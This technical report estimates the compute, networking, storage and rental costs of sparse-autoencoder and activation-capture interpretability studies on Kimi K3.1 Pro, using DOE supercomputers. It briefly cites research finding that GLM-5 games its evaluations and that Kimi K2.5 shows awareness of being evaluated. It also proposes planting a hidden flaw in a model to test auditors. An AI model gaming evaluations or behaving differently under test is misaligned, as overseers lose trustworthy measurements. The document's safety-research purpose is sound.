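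Experts can also move during a run. vLLM's *Expert Parallel Deployment* describes an optional load balancer that moves experts between GPUs and copies popular ones, because tokens can be spread very unevenly across experts. Capture code that identifies experts by their position on a GPU would mislabel any expert that has moved. Researchers can avoid this by saving each expert's own number or leaving the balancer off.

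Each K3 expert also processes only one token in 56 on average. Over 3 billion tokens, that gives each expert about 54 million, which is plenty. But a labelled set of 3,000 examples, with one vector taken from each, gives an average expert only about 54 vectors, and uneven routing leaves some experts with far fewer. A probe trained on a single expert would often have too little data.

### What studies of MoE internals have found

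Earlier researchers mostly counted how often the router chose each expert on text about subjects such as code or mathematics, and they disagreed about whether experts specialize by subject. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured what each expert contributes in *SAE Interprets MoE*. They trained SAEs with about a million features on the output of three MoE layers in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. Each layer has 128 experts and uses eight per token.

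Their method relies on the layer's output being a weighted sum of expert outputs. When feature i is active, its value splits exactly into one part per expert:

fᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · uⱼ) + bᵢ

Here uⱼ is the output of expert j, gⱼ is the weight the router gave it, wᵢ is the direction that detects the feature, and bᵢ is a constant. Averaging these parts over many tokens shows which experts drive which features.

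The experts' contributions to features were much more concentrated than the router's weights. In layer 30, the top-weighted expert received 23% of the weight on average, while the largest contributor to a feature supplied 51%. One or two experts dominated 85% of that layer's features. One expert mostly drove features about Java and Android, and another drove features about front-end web code. Much of this is not visible in counts of how often the router picks each expert.

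The same formula, with extra terms for the two shared experts, should work for K3 if its expansion from 3,584 to 7,168 numbers is a plain matrix multiplication. But K3 is over 90 times larger than Qwen3-30B-A3B, has seven times as many experts per layer and uses twice as many per token. Its experts could be more narrowly specialized, or they could share more features.

In *Mixture of Wide Experts*, Mankash, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tested models of up to 364 million parameters. They asked a language model to describe what each single entry of a layer's output responds to, then scored how well the description fitted new text. A standard MoE model scored 0.268 and an ordinary dense model 0.375. Their own MoE design, in which each expert writes to separate entries, scored 0.523, although the standard MoE model was the best at predicting text. If this holds for large models, the raw entries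 of an MoE layer are especially poor objects of study, which strengthens the case for SAEs. But K3 is more than 7,000 times larger than the largest model tested, so it is very uncertain whether the result applies to it.

Studies of larger MoE models have mostly looked at whole layers. *vLLM-Lens* cites work by Read and colleagues (2026), who found that GLM-5, with about 750 billion parameters, games its evaluations and that Kimi K2.5, with a trillion, shows awareness of being evaluated. They did not find the same in smaller models. Their results don't show what any individual expert does.

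### Changing activations

Adding a vector changes an activation h to h + αv, where v is a direction, such as that of an SAE feature, and α sets the strength. Removing a feature changes h to h − fᵢdᵢ, where fᵢ is the feature's activation and dᵢ is its direction in the SAE's decoder. Patching replaces h with the activation from the same layer when the model runs on a different text.

Mankash and colleagues give a small example of moving activations between texts. Their model continued "A right angle is 90" with "degrees" and "A rectangle has four" with "sides". When they added seven activation values from the first text to the second, the model continued the second with "degrees" instead.

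Under tensor parallelism, each GPU uses its own copy of h to compute its slice of the next sub-layer. If code changes h on only one GPU out of eight, that GPU computes its slice from the edited vector while the other seven use the original. The combined output matches no intended experiment, and the program raises no error. *vLLM-Lens* therefore applies steering on every GPU in the group, even though it captures activations on only one. Each GPU has to add the steering vector v after the all-reduce, because if all eight add it to their partial results beforehand, the total contains 8v.

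The change must also reach the right tokens. A batch can contain several texts, only some of which the researcher wants to edit. Under pipeline parallelism, different stages work on different batches at the same time, so an instruction to start steering immediately would affect different texts at different layers. *vLLM-Lens* avoids this by attaching the instruction to individual requests and looking up where each request's tokens are in the current batch.

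In an MoE model, an edit before the router can change which experts run. The output may then jump as the edit's strength α increases. To separate the effect of changed routing from the feature's direct effect, a researcher could run the experiment twice, once with free routing and once with the experts fixed to those of the unedited run.

In K3, a lasting edit has to go into one of the sources that the attention residuals mix, and its strength then varies from layer to layer. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the formula for the mixture that layer l reads:

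aₗ = Σᵢ αₗ,ᵢ vᵢ, with αₗ,ᵢ proportional to exp(qₗ · norm(vᵢ))

The vᵢ are the earlier sources, qₗ is a vector learned for that layer, and norm rescales each source to a standard size. Each later layer multiplies the edited source by a different weight, and the edit also changes the weights. The same steering vector could be strong at one layer and almost absent at another, so the researcher should record the weights with the results.

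Stronger steering doesn't always produce a stronger effect, even in a model without attention residuals. In *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model*, Goodfire steered DeepSeek R1, an MoE model with 671 billion parameters. Steering some features too strongly returned the model to its original behaviour, and steering them more strongly still made its output incoherent. An experiment that tries only one strength could therefore miss an effect.

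### How nnsight expresses an experiment

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) presents software that separates the experiment from the code that runs the model, so researchers don't have to rewrite that code for every experiment. The researcher writes ordinary PyTorch operations inside a block of code called a trace. Before executing them, the nnsight library builds an intervention graph, which lists the values to read from the model, the operations to perform on them and the places to write results back.

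An example in the paper uses Llama 3.1 8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The trace sets three entries inside layer 16 to 10 at the last token and saves the output. With this change, the model predicts "lie" instead of "truth". The edit takes three lines of code, and adding one setting sends the same experiment to a remote computer.

That remote computer can belong to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a US service that keeps large models loaded for researchers to share. When NDIF splits a model across GPUs, the first shard sends the whole intervention graph to the others. Every shard runs the graph alongside its slice of the model, so an edit reaches all of them at the same step. The first shard then gathers the results.

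An experiment can't use a value before the model has computed it. An edit at layer 20 can use values from layer 10, but not from layer 30 of the same pass. To copy a value from a later layer to an earlier one, the researcher needs a second pass.

The choice of library makes little difference to speed on small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues patched activations in Llama 3.1 8B on 32 prompts, and all four libraries they tested took about a third of a second. Loading the model took 5 to 21 seconds. Loading time grows with model size, so a team studying K3 would want to keep the model in memory across many experiments.

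Large models need faster underlying software. *vLLM-Lens* reports that on one GPU it captured activations from a 30-billion-parameter model about eight times as fast as the common Hugging Face library, and over ten times as fast as the version of nnsight that runs on vLLM. A newer version of nnsight matched *vLLM-Lens* on one GPU and was 1.9 times slower on four. But *vLLM-Lens* works only on the residual stream, while nnsight can read and change almost any part of a model, so nnsight or custom code is better for studying individual experts.

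### Why gradients cost more

Patching tests one change per run, while a gradient estimates, all at once, how much a slight increase in each entry of each activation would raise or lower a chosen output, such as the score of the next token. Researchers with thousands of features to test can use gradients to find the promising ones and then check those by patching. The estimate is less reliable for large edits, and it doesn't account for changes in which experts the router chooses.

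To compute gradients, a program runs the model forwards and then works backwards from the output. The backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as the forward pass if it computes gradients only for activations, not for weights. It also uses intermediate results from the layers it passes through. Storing one vector per token at each layer takes 175 GB for the 131,072-token batch discussed earlier, and storing the full set takes many times more. Programs often keep just those vectors and recompute the rest, which brings the total arithmetic to roughly that of three forward passes.

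Attention residuals can increase the memory needed. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that a simple implementation of the full version triples the saved activations, but that recomputing the attention outputs removes the increase. K3 uses the block version, which keeps fewer sources.

Programs built for fast prefill and generation discard intermediate results as they run. Smithery's *nnsight remote interpretability* notes that nnsight can't provide gradients when it runs on vLLM. A team that wanted gradients would need plain PyTorch or training software. LMSYS describes one training system, Miles, that computed gradients through K3 during a training run on 64 Nvidia GB300 GPUs.

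### From one server to many DOE nodes

Goodfire's eight GPUs shared one server, so traffic between them didn't cross a slower network. On DOE's machines, one copy of K3.1 Pro would occupy 4 to 16 nodes joined by the Slingshot network. A Frontier or El Capitan node can send about 100 GB a second over Slingshot, and an Aurora node can send about 200 GB.

The table shows estimated traffic for prefill on eight Frontier nodes, assuming 16-bit numbers and even routing. The estimate for tensor parallelism also assumes that each node adds up its own devices' results before sending them. The estimate for expert parallelism assumes that the program sends the compressed 3,584-number vector once per expert.

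| Split between the nodes | What crosses the network | Sent by each node per token | Highest speed the network allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism | Two all-reduces per layer | 4.7 MB | about 21,000 tokens per second |
| Expert parallelism | Inputs and outputs of experts on other nodes | 2.3 MB | about 43,000 tokens per second |
| Pipeline parallelism | Up to nine vectors at each stage boundary | 0.13 MB | about 775,000 tokens per second |

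For comparison, the GPUs' peak arithmetic rate would allow about 59,000 tokens a second, and real programs usually reach less than half of that. Tensor parallelism between nodes would therefore slow the work considerably, especially since the GPUs sit idle during each all-reduce. Expert parallelism is borderline, and pipeline parallelism sends too little data to have much effect on speed. Aurora's network is twice as fast, but its nodes do over three times as much arithmetic, so traffic would limit speed more there.

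Expert exchange also has a software problem. The fast library that llm-d uses for it needs InfiniBand or a similar network, and vLLM's instructions for setting it up include an Nvidia driver change that only an administrator can make. vLLM's default method, which gives every GPU all the tokens in the batch, requires neither. For K3, the default might also send less data between nodes, because a token's 16 experts are on about seven of the eight nodes anyway, and sending one copy per node takes less data than sending one per expert.

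Published measurements also favour pipelines. LMSYS tested K3 on eight GB300 GPUs in two nodes, with texts of about 8,000 tokens. An eight-stage pipeline reached about 1.7 times the top speed of a layout that used tensor and expert parallelism, and 91% of its communication overlapped with computation. The pipeline was slower only when processing a single request, because most stages then sit idle. That would affect a researcher who tests one prompt at a time, but not a capture run over billions of tokens.

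*vLLM-Lens* provides the most relevant test of interpretability work across nodes. It ran three lie-detection probes on 371 conversations, using nodes with four Nvidia H100 GPUs each:

| Model | Parameters | Nodes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 1 | 1 min 58 s |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 671 billion | 4 | 3 min 22 s |
| GLM-5 | 745 billion | 5 | 5 min 43 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | 4 | 4 min 26 s |

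The three large models used tensor parallelism within each node and pipeline parallelism between nodes. The tests ran on Britain's Isambard cluster, whose AI supercomputer also uses the Slingshot network, so the network is probably not an obstacle to this kind of study, at least at a trillion parameters. But the test was small and used Nvidia GPUs, so it can't be used to predict how fast Frontier would capture activations from 3 billion tokens.

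For the worked study, a team could give each of eight Frontier nodes about 12 layers and spread those layers' experts over the node's eight devices, so that all expert exchange stays inside a node. The 47th layer would be on the fourth node, so only that node would need capture code. The team could also leave out the last four nodes, because nothing after layer 47 affects its input. NDIF's *NNsight Best Practices* recommends stopping a run early for the same reason. The first 46 layers take up about 0.8 TB and need roughly half the arithmetic of the full model. Steering, computing gradients and generating text still require all 93 layers.

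Before a long run, the team should check the activations as well as the output for errors caused by splitting the model. While adapting SGLang for K3, the developers found a bug that made the state in the linear-attention layers slowly drift, even though every output looked right. For the training software, they ran the same tokens through two different layouts and compared the differences in every activation and gradient with the normal variation between runs. A team on Frontier could do this with a few hundred texts, using a pipeline layout and a slower tensor-parallel one.

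## How much computing do activation capture and dictionary training need?

Capturing activations from one layer of Kimi K3.1 Pro over 3 billion tokens would take roughly 450 to 1,000 node-hours on Frontier, and training an SAE with a million features on them would take about 200 more. All of Frontier's nodes together could do that much arithmetic in under ten minutes. A team could also rent GPUs for the study for several thousand dollars. A study needs computing on the scale of a supercomputer only when it trains large SAEs on every layer or many versions of each SAE.

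### What an SAE computes

Two numbers determine an SAE's size: d, the length of the activation vector, and n, the number of features in the dictionary. For K3.1 Pro, d is 7,168. The encoder equation given earlier used ReLU. A more general form allows any sparsity rule S and first subtracts the decoder's offset from the activation:

f = S(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

The rule S sets most of the n results to zero. The decoder is the same as before, and it rebuilds the activation from the columns of W_d whose features are still active. Training reduces the loss:

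L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λP(f)

The first term is the squared rebuilding error. P is a penalty on using features, and λ sets its weight. Three sparsity rules are common:

| Rule | Features that stay active | Penalty P |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | All with positive values | Sum of the feature values |
| TopK | The k largest | None needed |
| JumpReLU | Those above a threshold learned for each feature | Number of active features |

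Anthropic used ReLU for its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries. OpenAI preferred TopK because a penalty on the sum of the feature values also shrinks features that should be large (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*). TopK uses exactly k features for every token, however simple or complicated. JumpReLU avoids that constraint, and Google DeepMind chose it for its Gemma Scope suite (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024, *Gemma Scope*).

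### The cost of capture

Running one token through a model takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. For the worked study that gives

2 × 104 billion parameters × 3 billion tokens ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations

The formula omits attention's comparisons between positions, which add about 1% for texts of 2,048 tokens. Stopping the run before layer 47 would roughly halve the total.

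Converting operations to node-hours requires a guess about efficiency. A Frontier node peaks at about 1.5 petaflops. At 25% of that, capture takes about 450 node-hours. Goodfire's run on Kimi K2 Thinking suggests that 25% is optimistic. The model has about 32 billion active parameters, so an eight-GPU server processing 14,000 tokens a second runs at about 0.9 petaflops. Goodfire doesn't name its GPUs, but if each peaks near 1 petaflop, the server ran at about 11% of its peak. At 11%, Frontier would need about 1,000 node-hours. Goodfire was also using an inference server that other engineers had already tuned for its hardware, so a first attempt on Frontier could easily do worse.

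### The cost of training an SAE

For each token, a training step involves up to six matrix multiplications, and each takes 2 × d × n operations if the program treats the feature list as dense:

1. The encoder computes the feature values.
2. The decoder rebuilds the activation.
3. The program works out how to change the decoder's weights.
4. It works out how a change in each feature would affect the error.
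5. It works out how to change the encoder's weights.
6. It works out how to change the offset that the encoder subtracts from its input.

The total is 12 × d × n operations per token. With n = 1,048,576 (2²⁰, the usual "million" in this work), the worked study needs

12 × 7,168 × 1,048,576 × 3 billion ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁰ operations

We can check the formula against one of DeepMind's measurements. Lieberum and colleagues trained an SAE with 131,072 features on eight Google TPUv3 chips, taking 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens. They put this at 50.8% of the chips' peak performance. If the SAE was for Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 entries, the formula gives 52%. The measurement also shows that SAE training can use hardware quite efficiently, since it consists of a few very large matrix multiplications.

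Most of that work is multiplication by zero. If k is 64, the decoder needs only 64 of its million columns for each token, which takes about 0.9 million operations instead of 15 billion. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU kernels that skip the zeros in steps 2 to 5, and they avoided most of step 6 by summing its inputs across the batch first. Only step 1 has to stay dense, because finding the largest features requires computing all of them, so the saving is at most sixfold. An extra loss term that revives unused features adds back about 10%.

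| Step of the worked study | Operations | Frontier node-hours | Aurora node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture at 25% of peak | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 450 | 140 |
| Capture at 11% of peak | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 1,000 | 310 |
| Dense SAE training at 25% | 2.7 × 10²⁰ | 200 | 60 |
| SAE training with ideal sparse kernels at 25% | 0.45 × 10²⁰ | 33 | 10 |

Aurora looks better in the table only because its nodes have a higher peak rate. The table uses the same efficiency for both machines, but nobody has shown that they are equally efficient at either step.

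For K3.1 Pro, capture takes more compute than training one SAE until the dictionary reaches about 2.4 million features. Small models take little compute to run, so SAE training can be the bottleneck instead. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports that this was the case for Gemma 1 2B, where training ran at about 4,400 tokens a second on four TPU chips. Experience with small models can therefore mislead a team about which step to optimize.

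The SAE also has to fit in memory. Its 15 billion parameters need about 240 GB in 32-bit numbers, counting the weights, the gradients and the two running averages that the usual optimizer, Adam, keeps for each parameter. A single Frontier node could hold that. A dictionary of 16 million features would need 3.8 TB, or at least eight nodes. Gao and colleagues split their dictionary 512 ways. They also used batches of 131,072 tokens instead of the more common 2,048 or 4,096, because GPUs spend too much of their time on communication when batches are small.

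### Is one pass over 3 billion tokens enough?

A dictionary with a million features may need more training tokens than smaller ones. Lieberum and colleagues used 4 billion tokens for dictionaries of 16,000 features, 8 billion for most larger ones and 16 billion for those with a million. Gao and colleagues found that, for sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed before an SAE stops improving grows roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of features. At that rate, a dictionary 16 times as large would need about six times as many tokens and nearly 100 times as much computing.

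A team can train on the same captured tokens several times. Five passes would raise dense training to about 1,000 Frontier node-hours without any new capture. OpenAI made eight passes over 6.4 billion tokens in its comparisons on the small model GPT-2. But repetition doesn't add new examples of rare concepts. If a concept comes up once in 100 million tokens, 3 billion tokens contain only about 30 instances, however many passes the team makes. Capturing 16 billion tokens instead would take 2,400 Frontier node-hours at 25% of peak.

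Some of the computing also goes to "dead" features, which have stopped activating and are useless. Gao and colleagues note that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest SAE were alive. In their own tests, up to 90% of features died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in their largest SAE with countermeasures. For a million-feature dictionary, the share of features that die matters more than small differences in hardware efficiency.

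### Every layer and several sites

A forward pass computes all 93 layers anyway, so capturing activations from all of them takes no more arithmetic than capturing the last layer's, though the team needs somewhere to store the data. Training compute grows with every additional SAE. The table assumes dense training at 25% of peak, a million features and 3 billion tokens unless noted otherwise. The three sites in each layer are the mixture it reads, its attention output and its feed-forward output.

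| SAEs for K3.1 Pro | Number | Operations | Frontier node-hours | Aurora node-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site in every layer | 93 | 2.5 × 10²² | 18,000 | 5,600 |
| Three sites in every layer | 279 | 7.5 × 10²² | 55,000 | 17,000 |
| Three sites, five sparsity levels | 1,395 | 3.8 × 10²³ | 270,000 | 84,000 |
| The same with 16 billion tokens | 1,395 | 2.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 million | 450,000 |
| One site in one layer, 16 million features, 40 billion tokens | 1 | 5.8 × 10²² | 42,000 | 13,000 |

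DeepMind trained about five versions of each Gemma Scope SAE with different sparsity levels, because nobody knows in advance which value of k or λ will give the most useful features.

The last row uses the dictionary size and token count of OpenAI's largest GPT-4 SAE. Capturing activations for 40 billion tokens would add 6,000 Frontier node-hours at 25% of peak, or 13,500 at Goodfire's efficiency. Sparse kernels would reduce training from 42,000 node-hours to about 7,000, and capture would again be a large share of the total node-hours.

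### What published projects have spent

In the projects below, either companies trained SAEs on one layer of a very large model or researchers trained them on every layer of a small one.

| Project | Model studied | Coverage | Dictionary sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2024) | Claude 3 Sonnet | One middle layer | 1, 4 and 34 million |
| OpenAI (2024) | GPT-4 | One late layer | Up to 16 million |
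| Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma 2, 2 to 27 billion parameters | Over 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 with all sparsity levels | 16,000 to 1 million |
| Llama Scope (2024) | Llama 3.1 8B | 256 SAEs, covering every layer | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | Qwen3, 1.7 to 8 billion parameters | Every layer of the two smaller models | 16,000 and 65,000 on the smallest |
| Goodfire (2026) | Kimi K2 Thinking | One layer | Not published |

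For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the computing that trained GPT-3, or more than 6 × 10²² operations. Applying the 12 × d × n formula to their list of SAEs, with five sparsity levels each, also gives about 6 × 10²², which would take around 46,000 node-hours on Frontier. The three-site suite for K3.1 Pro, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, would need only about 20% more computing than Gemma Scope, which DeepMind finished in 2024 for models a hundred times smaller. The difference is small because the computing needed to train SAEs depends on a model's width and number of layers, and K3.1 Pro is only twice as wide as Gemma 2 9B.

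*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) took less computing. The suite has two dictionaries at each of 128 positions in the model, and by the same formula, training it would take about 10²¹ operations per billion tokens. The Qwen3 project, described in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), was smaller still, using 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs and about 9 billion training tokens. The paper also mentions two larger suites, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope. Gemma Scope 2 has over a trillion trained parameters, so training it would take about 6 × 10²¹ operations per billion tokens.

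The compute needed for the largest models is harder to estimate. Anthropic and OpenAI keep the widths of their models secret, so outsiders cannot apply the formula, which requires the width d. Goodfire gives the token count and speed of its Kimi run but not the dictionary size or the compute used to train the SAE. Its earlier SAE for Llama 3.3 70B also covers a single layer.

### Labelling the features

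A trained SAE's features have numbers but no names, so researchers usually have a language model read the texts that activate each feature most and propose a label. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens for K3.1 Pro, according to 虎嗅网's *Kimi最大迷思是，它什么都想要，但卡是有限的* (2026). At those prices, labelling a million features would cost about $16,000 if each feature took 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, including the model's reasoning.

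According to the same article, the off-peak prices of two Chinese "Flash" models are about a sixteenth of K3.1 Pro's, which would reduce the bill to around $1,000. Labelling all 279 million features in the three-site suite would cost about $280,000 at those prices, or $4.5 million with K3.1 Pro. Few teams would pay that, so most would probably label a feature only after finding it active in a case they care about.

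If K3.1 Pro did the labelling on Frontier, reading a million prompts of 3,000 tokens each (3 billion tokens in total) would take as much computing as the original capture. Writing the labels would take more, and generation is slower than reading. A smaller model makes more sense for this job.

Labels need checking too. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "the word stop" is too broad, but it scores well if the test uses only texts where the feature is active. A fair test also needs texts where the feature is inactive, and this takes more computing as features become rarer and more specific. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), one model wrote each label and a cheaper one used it to predict which new texts would activate the feature. To save money, the study tested each label on three texts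 that activated the feature and three that didn't, instead of five of each.

### How much better do SAEs get with more computing?

Rebuilding error falls steadily with more computing, but slowly. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* fits the error as

L(C) = aCᵇ, with b between −0.11 and −0.16

where C is the number of training operations. Ten times the computing reduces the error by 22% to 31%, and halving it takes somewhere between 75 and 550 times as much. Those SAEs worked on embeddings, vectors that summarize a whole text, so the exponents may differ for a layer of K3.1 Pro. Gao and colleagues found a power law for GPT-4's activations as well, with a floor that more computing doesn't seem to remove. They also found that larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, which is bad news for anyone who hopes that a million features will be enough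 for K3.1 Pro.

An SAE with low reconstruction error can still make a model much worse. When OpenAI replaced one layer's activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from the 16-million-feature SAE, the model predicted text about as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE scored 98.2% on a common scale that compares the damage with that from setting all the layer's activations to zero. Zeroing a layer damages a model so badly that even poor reconstructions score well on this scale.

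Low reconstruction error alone doesn't make an SAE useful to a safety researcher. An SAE with an unlimited dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly by storing a separate feature for each one, but those features would explain nothing. Gao and colleagues therefore also tested whether SAEs on GPT-2 contained features for 61 known distinctions, such as positive and negative sentiment, and whether removing a feature affected only a few output tokens. Larger dictionaries generally did better on both tests. He, Wang and colleagues found an exception in Qwen3-1.7B, where 65,000-feature SAEs for attention outputs preserved the model's performance less reliably than 16,000-feature ones. They suspect the larger dictionaries split stable features into inconsistent fragments.

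*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) argues that an SAE won't find the model's true basic concepts at any dictionary size. Larger dictionaries contain features that smaller ones miss, and many features can be broken down into others. For example, a feature for Einstein decomposes into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. If that is right, using more computing to train a larger SAE gives a more detailed description of K3.1 Pro, but not necessarily a more fundamental one.

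### When simple methods do better

DeepMind found that ordinary probes beat SAE-based ones at detecting harmful intent, and *Shaped SAEs* (Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) reviews similar results. On the SAE Probes benchmark, classifiers that used SAE features did not consistently beat classifiers that used the raw activations, even when training examples were scarce or mislabeled, the conditions where researchers had expected SAEs to help most. On AxBench, which tests steering and concept detection, simple methods were highly competitive. On MIB, which tests whether a method can locate the variables that cause a model's answer, SAE features gave no consistent improvement.

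A probe trained on 3,000 labelled texts of 500 tokens needs about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations on K3.1 Pro, or 0.2 Frontier node-hours at 25% of peak. Loading the model would probably use more node-hours than that. Capturing data for the SAE takes 2,000 times as much computing as the probe.

One defense of SAEs, which Noroozi and colleagues attribute to Peng and colleagues (2026), is that the benchmarks supply the concept, while SAEs are mainly useful for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. But this use is harder to evaluate, because there is no answer key for unexpected concepts. A convincing test would be to plant a hidden flaw in a large model and see whether a team with an SAE finds it sooner than a team without one.

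The other reply is that better SAEs close the gap. Noroozi and colleagues designed one that uses the same direction to detect a feature and to rebuild it, after a learned transformation of the activations. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat both raw activations and existing SAEs on the benchmark SAEBench, though its gains on SAE Probes were marginal. Each of the new SAEs was trained on only 29 million tokens, while the Gemma Scope SAEs in the comparison had been trained on billions. Training the largest new SAE would have taken about 2.6 × 10¹⁶ operations, a ten-thousandth of the number for the worked study's SAE. Better designs will probably come from experiments on small models with ordinary GPUs, so a team should probably wait to train a large suite on K3.1 Pro until it has picked a design that beats raw activations on some task.

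Capture is still useful because the same 3 billion saved vectors can be used for probes, SAEs and methods that don't exist yet. Reusing them avoids repeating capture, which takes more than two-thirds of the worked study's computing.

### Could a team just rent the GPUs?

Goodfire's capture took ten eight-GPU servers about six hours, or about 480 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary with the GPU and contract length. The run would cost about $1,400 at $3 per GPU-hour and less than $5,000 even at $10.

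K3.1 Pro has over three times as many active parameters as Kimi K2 Thinking, so at the same efficiency, capture would take about 1,550 GPU-hours. Training the SAE at 25% of peak would add 300. The total of 1,850 GPU-hours would cost about $5,600 at $3 an hour or $18,500 at $10. For comparison, Moonshot's paid service would charge $6,000 to read 3 billion tokens, at the prices 虎嗅网 gives. These sums are small for a safety team that already pays several researchers, and renting Nvidia GPUs would spare it most of the number-format and software problems it would meet on Frontier.

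The final run is rarely the main expense. K3.1 Pro needs two servers with eight H200s each, and renting them for a month of debugging and small experiments would cost about $35,000 at $3 per GPU-hour. Researchers also train many SAEs that they never publish while looking for good settings.

At $3 an hour and 25% of peak, training the three-site suite would cost about $250,000. Five sparsity levels would raise that to $1.3 million, or $6.7 million with 16 billion tokens per SAE. Testing features for causal effects also takes a lot of computing, because every test means running the model again. Removing each of a million features in turn on 100 texts of 500 tokens would take about 10²² operations, or 7,500 Frontier node-hours. Reusing the results of the first 46 layers, which the removal doesn't affect, could halve that.

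So a single layer doesn't need an exascale machine, and neither does a suite for every layer if the team has good sparse kernels and a few hundred thousand dollars. The best uses of Frontier or Aurora would be suites with several sparsity levels and tens of billions of tokens, or the same suite repeated on K3.1 Pro, Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek V4-Pro to see which features they share. The largest example's 1.5 million node-hours would occupy all of Frontier for about six days, but renting the equivalent would cost several million dollars, which few academic or non-profit groups could pay.

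## Where can the activations be kept?

One layer's activations for the worked study take up 43 TB. That fits easily on the disks of Frontier, Aurora or El Capitan, although a team on Aurora would have to request far more than the default quota. Storing all 93 layers would take 4 PB, which is also possible, but at that size rerunning the model is often better than saving everything.

### How much data a study produces

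The size of the saved data is a simple product:

size = tokens × width × bytes per number × layers

Storing the activations from one layer of Kimi K3.1 Pro in BF16 takes 3 billion tokens × 7,168 values × 2 bytes × 1 layer, or 43 TB. Kimi K2 Thinking has the same width and 61 layers, so storing all its layers for the same number of tokens would take 2.6 PB. Goodfire saved one of those layers over 3 billion tokens in about 33 TB after compression, 23% less than the formula gives.

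| Saved from K3.1 Pro, in BF16 | Tokens | Size |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | 3 billion | 43 TB |
| One layer | 40 billion | 573 TB |
| Every layer | 3 billion | 4.0 PB |
| Three sites in every layer | 3 billion | 12 PB |
| Three sites in every layer | 16 billion | 64 PB |

A team could cut the figures in the last two rows by a third by saving every attention and feed-forward output and recomputing, rather than storing, the mixtures that the layers take as input.

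Google DeepMind has worked with similar volumes. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 PiB (22.5 PB) of activations for Gemma Scope, using four bytes per number. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), needed about 110 PB of storage, according to Google DeepMind (2025). *Gemma Scope 2* covered every layer of five models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, whereas the first suite covered only a few layers of its 27-billion-parameter model.

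DOE's storage staff are also used to large requests. The head of Oak Ridge's storage group describes a single Frontier job that would generate 80 PB (insideHPC, *Orion*, 2023).

### What the machines offer

All three machines use a parallel file system called Lustre. A parallel file system looks to its users like one very large disk. Metadata servers track file names and locations, and hundreds of other servers hold the contents. The system can stripe a large file, or spread it over several servers, so that many nodes can read or write it at once. Aurora also has DAOS, a newer system built entirely on fast solid-state storage.

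| | Orion (Frontier) | Flare (Aurora) | DAOS (Aurora) | Lustre (El Capitan) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 679 PB | 91 PB | 230 PB in full | 404 PB |
| Peak speed | Disks: 5.5 TB/s read, 4.6 TB/s write | 0.65 TB/s | Over 25 TB/s in full, about 5 TB/s on the part open to users | Not listed |
| Usual starting quota | 50 TB per work area | 1 TB and 1 million files | By request, typically 100 TB or more | 500 TB and 100 million files |

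On Frontier, the worked study just fits within the listed quota. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's user guide, *Data Storage and Transfers*, adds that project storage has no hard limit and that teams should state how much they need when they apply. Orion also has an 11.5 PB flash tier that runs at 10 TB/s. Its disk tier may be somewhat smaller than the guide's figure, since *Data Management Practices on Large Multi-Tier Lustre Filesystems* (Frenza, Mohr and colleagues, 2026) puts it at 593 PB.

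Orion deletes files that nobody has read or changed for 90 days, and it has no backups. Training on the activations restarts the 90 days, but if a team captures them in January and doesn't use them until May, they may be gone. A council at OLCF reviews exemption requests weekly. For longer storage, each project gets 200 TB on an archive called Kronos, enough for activations from four layers.

On Aurora, a team has to negotiate a larger storage quota before it captures any activations. The default quota in the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility (ALCF) *Data Policy* is one forty-third of what the worked study needs, and a job that exceeds the quota's hard limit fails when it writes data. Asking for too much is also risky, because ALCF can cut the quota of a project that uses less than half its space after six months. When a project ends, its quota drops to zero immediately, and members lose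 access to the directory after 180 days. Anything they copy to tape is kept for two years.

DAOS is faster than Flare but less permanent. *Distributed Asynchronous Object Storage (DAOS) on Aurora* (Velusamy, 2025) reports that users had access to 128 of the 1,024 DAOS servers in November 2025. On those servers, a cosmology program wrote 5.2 TB a second, compared with 0.6 TB a second on Flare. ALCF's *DAOS Architecture* recommends settings that protect against the loss of three servers by storing 19 blocks for every 16 blocks of data. With those settings, the worked study would take up 51 TB. ALCF will eventually wipe the current system to enlarge it, according to the same guide, but will tell users beforehand. A team should therefore use DAOS as working storage and keep another copy of any data it needs to keep.

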